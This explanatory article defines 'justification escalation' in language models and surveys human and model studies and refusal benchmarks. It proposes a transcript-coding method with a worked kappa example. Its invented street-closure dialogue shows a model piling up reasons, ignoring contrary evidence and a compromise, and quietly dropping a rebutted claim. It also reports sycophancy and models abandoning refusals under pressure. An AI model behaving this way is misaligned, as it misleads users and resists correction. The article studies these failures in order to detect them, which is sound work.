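# Justification escalation in language models: how stated reasons accumulate and harden a position, and how to detect it

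## What justification escalation is

Justification escalation is a pattern in which a language model takes a position, keeps adding reasons for it during a conversation, and becomes less likely to change it, although no new evidence warrants this. The term is descriptive, and no research field uses it. The evidence comes from related research on people and on models, most of which covers only one part of the pattern.

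### A constructed example

In an invented conversation, a user asks a model whether a town should close its main street to cars. The model answers yes, because people on foot are safer without through traffic. The user then reports that shop takings fell after a similar town did the same. The model still recommends closure and adds that the air will be cleaner, that cafés will gain room for tables, and that takings usually recover after the first year. The user replies that the figures cover three years and show no recovery. The model drops the point about recovery and replaces it with the claim that the other town probably had too little parking nearby. Finally, the user asks whether closing the street on Saturdays would be a sensible trial. The model answers that full closure is the only responsible option.

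The model's *stance* is the position that a reader of the transcript would say it holds, here "close the street". This is a *policy stance* because it concerns what someone should do, as do recommendations, refusals and plans. The first "yes" becomes a *commitment* once it is in the text that the model reads, though the term doesn't imply inner resolve. A *justification*, or reason, is any statement the model gives in support of the stance, whether or not it helped produce the stance.

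*Accumulation* is growth in the number or elaborateness of the justifications. The model starts with one reason and has four after its second reply. In its third reply, it replaces one of them with a new reason, so it still has four but has used five in all.

*Hardening* can take two forms. The first is a rise in stated confidence without new supporting evidence. In the example, the model goes from "yes" to "the only responsible option" even though the only new evidence points the other way. The second is a fall in the probability that the same challenge changes the stance. A single transcript shows only one outcome, so measuring this probability requires *replay*, which means running the model again from a fixed transcript with one element changed. For example, the stance has hardened if the report about shop takings turns the model to "no" in 40 of 100 runs when it comes straight after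 the first answer, but in only 15 of 100 when it first comes after three rounds of argument (these numbers are also invented).

The reasons may not have caused the drop from 40 runs to 15. To find out, an experimenter needs a *matched control*, which is the same replay with only the element under test removed. Here, the three "yes" answers stay and the reasons go. If the report still changes the model's position in only 15 runs, the reasons had no effect, and the bare commitment or the length of the conversation is a more likely cause. If the figure returns to 40, the reasons caused the drop.

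Accumulation, hardening and a causal link from the first to the second don't always occur together. If a user asks for five more arguments, reasons accumulate, but the model may still reverse itself at the first good objection. A model can also repeat "yes" with growing certainty and give no new reasons, which is hardening without accumulation. Both can occur without one causing the other, for instance when a developer's instruction to defend the plan produces both the reasons and the stubbornness. Hardening might even cause accumulation, since a model that is unlikely to change its position has to write something when a user objects. Reasons may also slow a retreat without stopping it. A stance that softens over ten turns shows no hardening, but it might have softened in three if the model had not argued for it so thoroughly.

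*Justification escalation* means that, after a model commits to a position, its reasons accumulate and its position hardens without evidence that warrants either change. Separate evidence is needed to show that the reasons accumulate, that the position hardens, and that the accumulation causes the hardening.

### Standing firm without fault

The clause about evidence matters because a model can add reasons, keep its answer, and still be behaving well. Suppose a user insists that 7 times 8 is 54. The model answers 56, then describes seven rows of eight, then subtracts 14 from 70. It may also grow more confident. The new reasons are checkable and each independently supports the answer, while the user has only insisted. A detector that counts reasons and unchanged answers would flag this conversation along with the one about the street.

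Town planning questions don't have an answer key, as arithmetic problems do. Even in the constructed example, the model's position is partly defensible. Its first reason was safety, which the user never challenged. If safety was the main reason for its recommendation, the model could justifiably keep that recommendation after losing the argument about takings. But it could not justifiably call it "the only responsible option", because it had lost that argument and had never considered a Saturday trial, an obvious alternative.

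Without a known correct answer, it is hard to judge whether someone is holding a position too firmly. Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980) discuss this difficulty for human beliefs in *Perseverance of Social Theories*. They point out that to call someone too stubborn, one has to say how much the challenge should have changed their view, which is rarely possible in everyday cases. They also grant that persistence is often sensible, because a person whose view already has good support from several sources should scrutinize a single challenge to it. They therefore led different people to opposite beliefs with equally weak evidence and tested whether both groups held on, since both could not be right. The same approach suits policy stances in models. If a model that starts from "close the street" defends closure to the end, and the same model started from "keep it open" defends traffic just as firmly,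 then its position depends on the starting point rather than the merits.

The opposite failure, *sycophancy*, is better known. It means changing an answer to agree with the user without a good reason. A sycophantic model would have dropped the closure plan as soon as the user sounded doubtful. Dropping it because of the takings figures would not be sycophantic, since those are evidence. A reversal alone therefore doesn't show sycophancy, just as a refusal to reverse doesn't show escalation. The two failures can also look alike. If the user had favoured closure from the start, a model that piled up arguments and ended in certainty might have been doing so only to agree with the user. Transcripts in which the user and model disagree are far more informative for telling the two apart.

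### How a model meets its own earlier words

At each turn, a language model receives the whole conversation again, including its own earlier replies, and writes the next reply from that text. It does not ordinarily remember the conversation between replies. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, calls the interface stateless and tells developers to send the full history every time. A trial feature can store the conversation on Anthropic's side for a few minutes so that developers don't have to resend it. The guide adds that earlier assistant turns need not have come from Claude, since a developer can write them.

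So at the fourth turn of the street conversation, the model has only a transcript in which an assistant has recommended closure three times, and no memory of deciding anything. Experimenters can use this by inserting *planted text*, which is placed in the model's earlier turn as if the model had written it, or by deleting or rewording what the model did write.

In practice, a model may not see everything it wrote earlier. Many current models write a *chain of thought*, reasoning text that comes before the answer or action, and this text may be gone by the next turn. In long tasks, the history can also outgrow the model's context, the amount of text it can take in at once, and the software then replaces the full history with a *compaction summary* of the earlier work. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) describes both practices in products such as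 Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, which discard or move out reasoning traces and tool outputs, and summarise early turns when space runs short. A summary of the street conversation might keep the recommendation and lose the takings figures. The model would then reread a conclusion without the main objection to it, and a person who saw only the final context couldn't tell that the objection had ever come up.

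Earlier text can influence a later reply in at least three ways, and they call for different remedies.

- It can act as evidence. The claim that takings usually recover stands in the transcript as a flat statement, with no sign of whether anyone checked it. A model that takes it as a fact about towns will reason from it, correctly in form and wrongly in substance.
- It can act as an instruction to be consistent. A transcript in which the assistant favours closure is a transcript in which the assistant, if the text continues in character, goes on favouring closure.
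- It can simply be something to copy: a phrase, a layout, an order of points, a mistake.

Changing the speaker helps to tell these apart. If the recovery claim works as evidence, it should influence the model about as much in a consultant's report as in the model's own turn. If the influence comes from consistency, it should weaken when someone else makes the claim. Copying should appear even in details unrelated to the stance.

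None of these influences is bad in itself. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026), a study of how earlier conversation affects AI answers, notes that context can supply missing constraints or anchor a model to outdated material, so a changed answer is not necessarily better or worse.

Huang and colleagues give the clearest case of copying. A user had asked for code that plots data with a method called UMAP, and later asked for a different method, t-SNE. When the context included the model's earlier reply, the model carried over a distance measure from the old code and introduced a bug. Without that reply, it wrote correct code. Huang and colleagues also compared full and shortened histories of real conversations across four models, using GPT-5 as an *LLM judge*, a language model that scores or classifies another model's text. Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often gave answers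 as good as or better than those from the full history. With the full replies included, models tended to repeat their earlier answers instead of addressing the new request. This repetition looks a lot like accumulation in the text, so a growing list of reasons may not reflect a strategy.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, measured the influence of a model's own words more directly. They took finished conversations in which a user reveals a task piece by piece, replaced every earlier model reply with the word "Acknowledged", left the user's messages unchanged, and had the same model generate the last reply again. The normalized score rose by an average of 0.027 across 2,973 conversations, five models and six kinds of task. Shorter text did not cause this small gain, since on a smaller set the score rose by 0.069 with the one-word filler and by 0.068 with filler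 as long as the original replies.

They then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations, chosen because the model had done worse than when it got the whole task in one message. In 63.7% of these conversations, replacing at least one of the replies improved the outcome, but 57.6% of all replacements changed nothing. The tasks were things like coding and arithmetic, so the results show that a model's own words can alter what it does later, but not whether they harden a stance. The results also give reason to doubt that every reason in a transcript affects what follows, and most may have no effect.

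### The human studies behind the idea

People suspected that stating reasons entrenches a position long before language models existed. Most of the vocabulary comes from three psychological studies, some more solid than others.

*Escalation of commitment* means putting more resources into a failing course of action because one chose it earlier. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) had 240 business students role-play investing a company's money, and varied whether they were responsible for the first investment and whether it turned out well. According to Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), who rebuilt the exercise for a language model in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, the key finding was that people were most likely to escalate when they had made the first decision themselves and it had gone badly.

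That result has not replicated reliably. Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, tried to replicate it with 365 participants and found no escalation; people invested more in the more promising projects. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists that failure and one mixed result. A preregistered attempt, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), reports partial support. Staw's experiment was also about investing money, not defending arguments, and self-justification is only one possible explanation. Barkett and colleagues list others, including sunk costs and the sense that a project is nearly finished.

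Anderson, Lepper and Ross come much closer to the causal question, because they varied whether people gave an explanation. In their second experiment, students read about one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter. Half saw cases suggesting that risk-takers make better firefighters, and half saw the reverse. Some students then explained the link in writing. The experimenters told them all that the cases were invented, and asked how often they personally thought good and bad firefighters would choose the risky option on new test questions.

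On that measure, the two halves were 80.6 percentage points apart when nobody had told them that the cases were invented. Among students who were told, the gap was 36.0 points if they had written no explanation and 67.6 points if they had written one beforehand. There were only ten students in each group, and the effect of explaining was not clear on one of the three measures of belief, though it was clear on the combined score. Still, the experiment tested whether producing reasons makes a belief outlive its evidence, and found that it did. Each student explained only once, at an experimenter's request, so we can't tell from this study whether adding more reasons would strengthen the belief further.

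In their first experiment, some students gave a general cause, such as the need to take risks in a burning building, while others only restated what was in the two cases. Beliefs survived better in the first group, presumably because a general cause still supports the belief after the cases are discredited. The second experiment found a difference in the same direction, but it was not significant. The distinction between general causes and restated details is useful for sorting reasons in a transcript.

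Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, studied the reasons people give for their positions. They asked 325 people about affirmative action, university tuition, the nuclear freeze and capital punishment. Some wrote down their thoughts before stating a position and others afterwards. Some expected to defend their views to another person and others were anonymous. Stating a position first was enough to produce more supporting reasons. The participants were mostly liberal, and those who stated a position first listed 2.16 liberal thoughts per issue, compared with 1.72 for those who wrote down their thoughts first.

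Committing to a position before thinking it through made little difference to how complex anonymous people's reasoning was. But among people who expected to face a listener of unknown views, complexity on a seven-point scale was 1.39 for those who committed first and 2.05 for those who thought first. In a human parallel to sycophancy, people who knew that their listener was liberal or conservative shifted towards that listener's views, but only if they had time to write down their thoughts before answering.

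The human studies suggest hypotheses about models but are not evidence about them. The students had reputations to protect and would remember what they had said, while a model has a transcript. The hypotheses deserve testing because models learned from an enormous amount of text by people who defend their past decisions, but the human results don't always carry over. In the model version of Staw's exercise, OpenAI's o4-mini, when it decided alone, gave less than a quarter of the new money to the failing division it had picked. Following the human studies, an experimenter can vary who made the first decision, whether the model wrote out an explanation before a retraction, and whether it stated its stance before or after its reasons.

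### Where to find the research

Nobody labels this work "justification escalation", so a reader has to search for its parts. Escalation of commitment has several names. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) gives "commitment bias" as a synonym, and Barkett and colleagues mention the economists' terms "sunk-cost fallacy" and "lock-in" for similar tendencies. The terms in the table overlap but are not interchangeable. For example, a paper that demonstrates post-hoc rationalization shows something about where reasons come from, but may not show whether the stance became harder to shift.

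| Term | Meaning | What it can help to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation of commitment | Putting more resources into a failing course of action because one chose it earlier | Whether an earlier decision weighs on a later one |
| Choice-supportive bias | Rating an option more highly because one chose it | Whether a commitment raises confidence |
| Belief perseverance | Keeping a belief after its evidence has collapsed | Whether explaining a belief protects it |
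| Belief entrenchment | A statistical tendency for belief updates to go in the direction of the belief already held | Whether a stance drifts towards certainty |
| Defensive bolstering | Devoting one's thinking to justifying a position already taken | Whether commitment produces more one-sided reasons |
| Post-hoc rationalization | Producing reasons for an answer that was already settled | Whether the reasons did any work |
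| Motivated reasoning | Reasoning whose conclusions follow from what would suit a goal more than from the evidence | Whether a goal is steering the argument |
| Context pollution | Errors and habits in a model's earlier replies that spread into later ones | Whether the model is merely copying itself |

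## Situations in which models escalate, and situations in which they do not

Anyone with thousands of transcripts has to choose which ones to read for escalation. The most helpful experiments for making this choice vary who made the earlier decision, whether the model seemed free to make it, and whether other models took part. Most of them measure the model's final ratings or how it allocates money, so they can show when a model keeps its position despite bad news, but usually not whether it did so because of the reasons it gave.

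### A model deciding alone

Barkett and colleagues rebuilt Staw's investment exercise for the April 2025 version of OpenAI's o4-mini and ran 6,500 trials. The model played a lone investor in 2,000 trials, an adviser in 2,000, and an executive under heavy personal pressure in 2,000. In the other 500, two models deliberated.

The lone investor is a financial executive at a company with falling profits. The model reads ten years of financial figures and puts $10 million of research money into one of two divisions, Consumer Products or Industrial Products. The model then reads that senior management is watching and that the executive's job depends on sound judgment. Five years later in the story, the chosen division has done well or badly, and the model splits another $20 million between the two divisions. In half the trials, a predecessor made the first investment and the model makes only the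 second. The table shows how much of the $20 million went, on average, to the division that had received the first investment.

| Who made the first investment | Division then did badly | Division then did well |
|---|---|---|
| The model | $4.65 million | $14.41 million |
| A predecessor | $5.18 million | $14.19 million |

The model allocated the money according to past results. It gave its own failed choice about half a million dollars less than it gave a predecessor's, so responsibility had a small effect in the opposite direction to Staw's finding. In 500 trials, it never gave its own failed choice more than $8 million of the $20 million.

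This is good evidence that making a decision isn't enough to make o4-mini put more money into it. It is weaker evidence about conversations like the one about the street, because nobody argued with the model between the two investments, so it had no need to keep adding reasons. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that escalation may need longer engagement than a single decision allows.

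In the adviser trials, a vice-president who had made the first investment without the model proposed putting the new money into either the same division or the other one. When the first division had done badly and the vice-president wanted to reinvest in it, the model supported the plan in none of 500 trials. The remaining figures are puzzling because the model supported leaving a failing division in only 12.6% of trials but leaving a recovering one in 85.8%, the reverse of sensible advice and of what the same model did as an investor. The paper's overall figure of 26% support for escalation includes the trials in which the vice-president proposed to move the money, so it doesn't measure escalation. The adviser trials deserve little weight until someone checks how the answers were coded.

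*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* has a simpler test of responsibility, run on 20 models. Each model is given a past decision and evidence that it was wrong, then rates how strongly it intends to change the decision, from 0% to 100%. In one version the decision was the model's own, and in the other it was someone else's. The score is the difference between the two ratings divided by the larger one, so 0 means that authorship made no difference, and a positive score means that the model was less inclined to change its own decision. GPT-4o averaged 0.12, the score a model would get if it gave 50% for someone else's decision and 44% for its own. By comparison, GPT-4o scored 0.60 on anchoring, the pull of an arbitrary number on an estimate.

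In a related test from the same study, the model reads a proposal and a list of arguments against it, then counts how many of the arguments are relevant. In one of the test's two versions, the model has already decided on the proposal. GPT-4o scored 0.00, so a prior decision did not make it dismiss more objections.

These scores are out of date, since the study is from 2024 and developers have replaced the models it tested. The design is still worth reusing with one change. The prompt tells the model that it made an earlier decision, but the context contains no reply in which the model argued for that decision. Inserting such a reply would test the effect of the argument as well as the effect of telling the model that the decision was its own.

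Reviewers can therefore review transcripts last when a single model is given clear figures about an earlier choice and then asked a neutral question about what to do next.

### Models deliberating together

The results changed when Barkett and colleagues had two models discuss the second investment. In all 500 of these trials, the models were responsible for a first investment that had gone badly, and they could exchange three rounds of messages before the decision. Peers who decided jointly escalated in 249 of 251 trials (99.2%). When one model decided as vice-president and the other only advised as an assistant, the vice-president escalated in 115 of 249 trials (46.2%).

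If "escalated" means giving the failing division more than half of the money, the model investing alone never escalated, because it never gave that division more than $8 million. By that definition, even the pair with a clear boss would have escalated far more than the model alone.

Inconsistencies in the paper call for caution about the size of the effect. The paper reports that Consumer Products received an average share of 0.487 of the money across all trials, but 0.462 and 0.992 in the two arrangements, which would average about 0.73. The figures for the two arrangements match the escalation rates exactly, so somebody probably copied them into the wrong column. The discussion also lists deliberation among the studies in which the model behaved rationally, but later describes the peer result as perhaps the most concerning of all. The 99.2% escalation rate needs replication before anyone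 relies on it.

Peers may do worse because each model treats the other's agreement as independent support, although both are copies of the same model and likely to make the same mistakes. An assistant, whose job is to advise, may have more room to object. But the experiment measured final allocations, so it doesn't show whether the peers accumulated reasons. It also has no condition in which one model writes three rounds of notes to itself before deciding. If that model also escalated, the cause would be the extra text rather than the discussion with a peer.

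For now, conversations in which several models endorse the same struggling plan are among the first worth reviewing. They are also easy to examine because the messages show which reasons each model had read before it agreed.

### Pressure written into the prompt

In the last 2,000 trials, a model acting alone appeared to escalate. It played a vice-president of finance who had championed one division for more than two decades, and it had to split $50 million between that division, which was declining, and a rival that was gaining ground. It gave the declining division 68.95% of the money on average, and at least 60% in 97.45% of trials.

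The prompt probably caused much of the escalation. It describes a character whose stock options depend on the declining division, who is going through a divorce, has a child's college fees to pay, and could lose both job and reputation. It also describes the decision as one that will shape the character's future and legacy, and instructs the model to weigh the trade-offs as a leader dealing with sunk costs, reputation and professional identity. An executive with those stock options has a reason to fund the division even if someone else championed it, and a model that plays this executive convincingly is following its instructions.

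Several other features make the figure hard to interpret:

- There was no version of the story without the pressure. Barkett and colleagues compared the result with an even split, but nothing shows that an unpressured model would have split the money evenly.
- The model made no first investment. The prompt supplied the whole history, so the model never returned to a decision of its own.
- The lower quartile and the median were both 64.61%, and the upper quartile and the maximum were both 83.60%. About half of the trials or more must therefore have landed on one of two exact values, and the 2,000 trials contain much less independent evidence than their number suggests.

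A better test would keep the biography but move the stock options to the rival division. If the model still favoured the division it had "championed", attachment to the past would be affecting its choice in a way that self-interest could not explain.

The result is still useful to someone choosing transcripts, because real system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) also assign roles and stakes. If a system prompt casts the model as the architect of a product whose launch must succeed, the model has a reason to defend the design before any user objects. It helps to read the system prompt first, because a model that has been given an interest in one answer may be stubborn because it is following the prompt. In that case, the remedy is to edit the prompt.

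### Writing for one side

The lone investor never had to argue at length for its choice before deciding again. *Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing the effect of such writing, using GPT-4o. It adapted a method from psychology in which people write an essay against their own views and then report their attitude. People often move towards what they wrote, especially if they believe they chose to write it.

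In the first study, GPT-4o wrote 50 essays in favour of Vladimir Putin, 50 against him, and 50 about the normal distribution as a control. The experimenters then announced an unrelated task and told the model to ignore the essay and answer from its broad knowledge. It rated Putin on four seven-point questions about his leadership and his effect on Russia. The ratings moved in the direction of the essay after both favourable and hostile essays. The gap between these two conditions was 3.8 standard deviations, where one standard deviation is the typical spread of ratings within a condition.

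The second study, with 900 runs, varied whether GPT-4o appeared to have a choice. In half of the runs, the experimenters told it to write a particular essay. In the other half, they told it that it could choose freely, but that they already had more essays of one kind and would find the other kind more useful. The gap was 3.2 standard deviations without the choice and 4.2 with it.

Lehr and colleagues call these effects enormous by the standards of human research, but repeated runs of one model probably vary less than separate people do, and a small spread inflates the effect size. The average ratings, which put all the runs on a common scale, are easier to interpret. The gap was about 1.76 without choice and 2.32 with it, so roughly three quarters of the shift appeared even when the model had no choice, and the wording about choice added the rest. This addition was clear for favourable essays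 but smaller for hostile ones, where it fell short of significance in a simple comparison of the numeric ratings. A fuller analysis, which allowed for the choice wording slightly raising ratings overall, found the effect of choice for both kinds of essay.

Lehr and colleagues tested whether choice had an effect because GPT-4o wrote more persuasive essays when it had a choice, and then responded to the better arguments. They had Claude 3.5 rate all 600 Putin essays for quality and positivity, and adjusting for these ratings barely changed the effect. They concluded that GPT-4o shows something that functions like a human self, but left open how closely the mechanism resembles the human one.

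Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) dispute this in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*. They repeated the first study three times and varied who supplied the essay. Ratings of Putin shifted toward the essay's position whether the model had written it or the user had pasted it in. They argue that the model responds to whatever text is in its context, and that the result can be explained without referring to a self. They also point out that small, arbitrary changes in a prompt can alter a model's output a great deal, so the effect of the words "freely choose" may be an example of this.

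Their experiment helps to separate the ways earlier text can influence a reply. If a user's essay also shifts the ratings, the model may be treating the essay as evidence or copying it, and the basic shift can be explained without a pull towards consistency. But they did not repeat the comparison between choice and no choice, so the part of the result that most resembles escalation of commitment remains unexplained. In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr and colleagues stress that part, deny having claimed that the model is sentient, and say that their new data invalidate the critics' evidence.

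Neither side tested whether the arguments in the essay mattered. A test would need a condition in which the model gives a one-line verdict on Putin without reasons. If the verdict alone moved the later ratings as far as a full essay, the reasons would have added nothing to the effect.

The effect may also depend on the setup. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) put simulated people, each run by a language model, through three classic experiments on attitude change. In one, the boring-task experiment, people praise a dull task to someone else and then report how much they enjoyed it. A minimal version of the simulated person, without the added psychological theory, showed no attitude change in any condition. It is still worth checking transcripts in which a model first writes persuasive text at a user's request and later gives its own opinion on the same subject, because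 the user may have unintentionally produced that opinion.

### Refusals

Refusals ought to be a good place to look for justification escalation, because a refusal is a policy stance and models often explain it at length. However, there seems to be no published study of whether a refusal becomes harder to reverse once the model has explained it. The available studies measure how often refusals last, which doesn't show whether they hardened, since a refusal that lasts through ten requests may have been just as firm at the first.

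*BLINDSPOT* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that use tools over long tasks, measures the share of initial refusals that models later abandon under continued pressure. The share was 8% for Claude Opus 4.6, no more than 10% for GPT-5.6 Sol, more than a quarter for GPT-4o, 47% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 60% for Mistral Large 3. Many models therefore have the opposite problem to hardening. When a model does keep refusing a dangerous request, that firmness is desirable.

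Longer interaction doesn't seem to consistently raise or lower refusal rates. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compared refusal rates after a single exchange with rates at the end of multi-turn tasks. Four of the eight models refused more often in the longer tasks and four refused less often, with an average difference of about six percentage points. The two tests also used different prompts and tools, so this comparison is only a rough check.

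A researcher could run the missing experiment by deleting the explanation from refusals, leaving only "I can't help with that", and then sending the same follow-up to the original and edited versions.

Some refusals reverse by chance. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) measured this by taking harmless prompts that a model had refused once and asking each four more times from scratch. The share of these prompts that the model sometimes answered ranged from 1.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 15.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Claude Opus 5 at 10.1%. Changes of answer after a follow-up are weak evidence that the follow-up had an effect unless they occur more often than this baseline.

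A comparison of explained and unexplained refusals also has to stay within one model, because comparing across models would mislead. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), which put sixty models through nine scenes with a pushy user, found that newer models hold their position more often, and that how they hold it, such as by giving a warning or offering an alternative, depends on the company that made them. If one company's models both explain more and yield less, the explanations may not be the cause.

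Finally, a model may give its reasons too late for them to affect its decision. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that, in a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence of the chain of thought largely settled whether it refused, at least on prompts where the outcome varied from run to run. Even opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to different outcomes. Reasons written after that point can't have produced the refusal, though they might still affect what happens when the user asks again.

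In *Who Flips?* (2026), researchers asked models to write arguments for wrong answers and later challenged them with such arguments. A model's refusals to write the arguments did not predict how well it resisted them, and models that refused often could still change their answers often when challenged.

### The conditions side by side

The table leaves out the adviser trials with puzzling figures. "Gap" is the difference in average rating between models that wrote for Putin and models that wrote against him, measured in standard deviations.

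| Role | Responsible for the earlier decision? | Apparent choice | Peers | Finding | Model and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone investor | Yes | Yes | None | No escalation: 23% of new money to the failing division | o4-mini, Barkett and colleagues |
| New executive | No, a predecessor was | No | None | No escalation: 26% to the failing division | o4-mini, Barkett and colleagues |
| Adviser, when the vice-president wants to reinvest in a failing division | No | No | None | Supported in 0 of 500 trials | o4-mini, Barkett and colleagues |
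| Vice-president with an assistant | Yes | Yes | One subordinate | Escalation in 46.2% of trials | o4-mini, Barkett and colleagues |
| Joint decision-maker | Yes, shared | Yes | One equal | Escalation in 99.2% of trials; needs replication | o4-mini, Barkett and colleagues |
| Executive with personal stakes | Only in the backstory | No | None | 69% to the declining division; no pressure-free comparison | o4-mini, Barkett and colleagues |
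| Manager reviewing a past decision | Varied | No | None | Slightly more attached to its own decision (0.12) | GPT-4o, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* |
| Essay writer under orders | Wrote the essay | No | None | Ratings followed the essay: gap 3.2 | GPT-4o, Lehr and colleagues |
| Essay writer with a choice | Wrote the essay | Yes | None | Larger shift: gap 4.2 | GPT-4o, Lehr and colleagues |
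| Agent refusing a dangerous request | Yes | Yes | None | 8% to 60% of first refusals later gave way, for the models quoted above; hardening untested | Several, *BLINDSPOT* |

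## Listing and classifying the reasons in a transcript

By reading a transcript closely, a reviewer can find out whether reasons accumulated. To find out whether the position hardened and whether the reasons caused it to, the reviewer needs replays. A good list of reasons makes those replays easier to design because it shows which statements to remove.

### A reading procedure

The reviewer makes one row for each reason and works through the transcript in this order.

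1. Mark the first commitment, which is the first reply from which a reader could report a stance. Write the stance down in one sentence, and note whether the user or the system prompt supplied it.
2. Number the user's objections from that point on. Include evidence against the stance, attacks on a particular reason, and proposals that compete with the stance.
3. Split each reply into separate reasons. Two statements are separate if one could be false while the other is true. An example belongs to the reason it illustrates, and a bare repetition of the stance is not a reason.
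4. Label each reason as new, restated or a replacement. A restated reason makes an earlier point in other words. A replacement takes over from a reason that the user rebutted and the model stopped defending. Everything else is new.
5. Record whether the reason answers the user's last objection. The test is whether the objection would lose force if the reason were true, so the reader doesn't have to decide first whether it is true.
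6. Record whether anyone could check the reason, and write down what they would look up.
7. Record which side the reason favours: the original stance, a rival position or neither.
8. Record each concession, then read on and record what changed afterwards, such as the stance, its stated confidence or the next recommendation. "Nothing" is a common and informative entry.

A reason that someone could check differs from one that someone has checked. Sánchez (2026) makes a similar distinction between citations and receipts in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, an audit of models that answer questions from folders of financial documents. A citation is a pointer that the model asserts, and a receipt is one that a third party can verify against a stored file. A reason with an impressive citation should stay in the "could check" column until somebody opens the source.

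A model can also concede in two ways, by accepting the user's claim or by withdrawing its own. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) presents a debating platform for people and models that separates the two. The platform sorts sentences into six moves: claiming something, asking why, giving a reason, questioning, conceding and retracting. It also keeps a list of what each speaker is committed to. Claims and reasons add entries to the speaker's list, a concession adds the opponent's claim, and a retraction removes an entry. To handle restated points, a language model merges entries that mean the same thing.

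The running list helps catch reasons that the model drops without retracting. In the street conversation, the model stopped saying that takings recover after a year but never retracted it, so the claim would still be on the list even though the user had rebutted it.

For some transcripts, a reader can also mark whether a reason states a general cause or only repeats a detail, as in the firefighter experiments. If the transcript comes from an agent that takes actions, the reader can label its reasons with the categories in the UK AI Security Institute's list of invalid justifications.

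### The street conversation, coded

The table applies the procedure to the invented conversation about closing a main street.

| Reply | New | Restated | Replacement | Answer the last objection | Could be checked | Favour closure | Concessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: safety | 1 | 0 | 0 | No objection yet | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2: air, cafés, recovery | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 3: parking | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
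| 4: "only responsible option" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The user raised three objections: the fall in takings, the three years without recovery, and the Saturday trial. An objection counts as answered if at least one reason in the next reply bears on it. The model answered the first with its claim about recovery and the second with its claim about parking, but it gave no reason against the trial. The share of objections answered is therefore 2 out of 3, or 67%.

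A stricter reader might count the trial as a suggestion, not an objection, which would raise the share to 100%. Reviewers should decide how to classify such cases before they start. The choice matters a great deal here because ignoring a compromise is among the worst things the model did.

To calculate the share of new reasons that favour the original stance, the reviewer counts new and replacement reasons given after the first commitment and leaves out restatements. All four (air, cafés, recovery and parking) favour closure, so the share is 100%. The safety argument doesn't count because it came with the commitment.

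Neither share measures how good the answers were. Somebody could check all four later reasons by looking at takings in other towns or counting parking spaces, but nobody in the conversation did. The model also conceded nothing, although the user's second objection had refuted one of its claims.

A share of 100% doesn't prove misconduct either, since the model that correctly defended 56 as the product of 7 and 8 would score the same. The score is suspicious in the street conversation because the user kept supplying opposing evidence and the model never included any of it among its own considerations.

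### Why long replies and raw counts mislead

Many users ask for more arguments, so a raw count of reasons partly measures how often they ask. It is best to mark requested reasons and exclude them when calculating the shares. Requests for more detail are harder to classify, because the model may respond by explaining old reasons or by adding new ones. Only the added reasons belong in the "new" column, still marked as requested.

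If a model gives about six reasons on almost any question, six reasons after an objection are normal for it. The reviewer needs a baseline from the same model, such as the number of reasons it gives when a user asks a neutral follow-up question of similar difficulty. Differences in raw counts between models mostly reflect how much each one writes.

Length can even be misleading. The last reply in the street conversation is the most stubborn of the four, although it is the shortest and contains no reasons. A long reply may mostly repeat earlier ones, as Huang and colleagues found.

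Shares are safer than counts because a wordy model inflates both the numerator and the denominator, but they are still unstable in short transcripts. If one of the four reasons had supported the other side, the share would have been 75% instead of 100%.

### How to measure agreement between two readers

Two people should code some of the same transcripts. They first have to agree on how to split the text into reasons, since they can't compare labels on different units. Each then labels every reason in the same numbered list without seeing the other's labels.

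Simple percentage agreement is too generous, because two readers who both use one label most of the time will often match by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. In this invented example, two readers label 100 reasons as follows.

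| | Reader B: new | Reader B: restated | Reader B: replacement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A: new | 48 | 7 | 5 | 60 |
| Reader A: restated | 6 | 18 | 1 | 25 |
| Reader A: replacement | 4 | 1 | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 58 | 26 | 16 | 100 |

Readers A and B agree on 48 + 18 + 10 = 76 of the 100 reasons, so the observed agreement is 0.76. Reader A used "new" for 60% of reasons and reader B for 58%. If they had applied their labels at random in those proportions, both would have chosen "new" for 0.60 × 0.58 = 0.348 of the reasons. The same calculation gives 0.065 for "restated" and 0.024 for "replacement", so the chance agreement is 0.348 + 0.065 + 0.024 = 0.437. Kappa is (0.76 − 0.437) / (1 − 0.437), or about 0.57.

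Of the 24 disagreements in the table, 13 are about whether a reason is new or restated, so the readers should write a clearer rule for when two statements make the same point, and then code a fresh batch.

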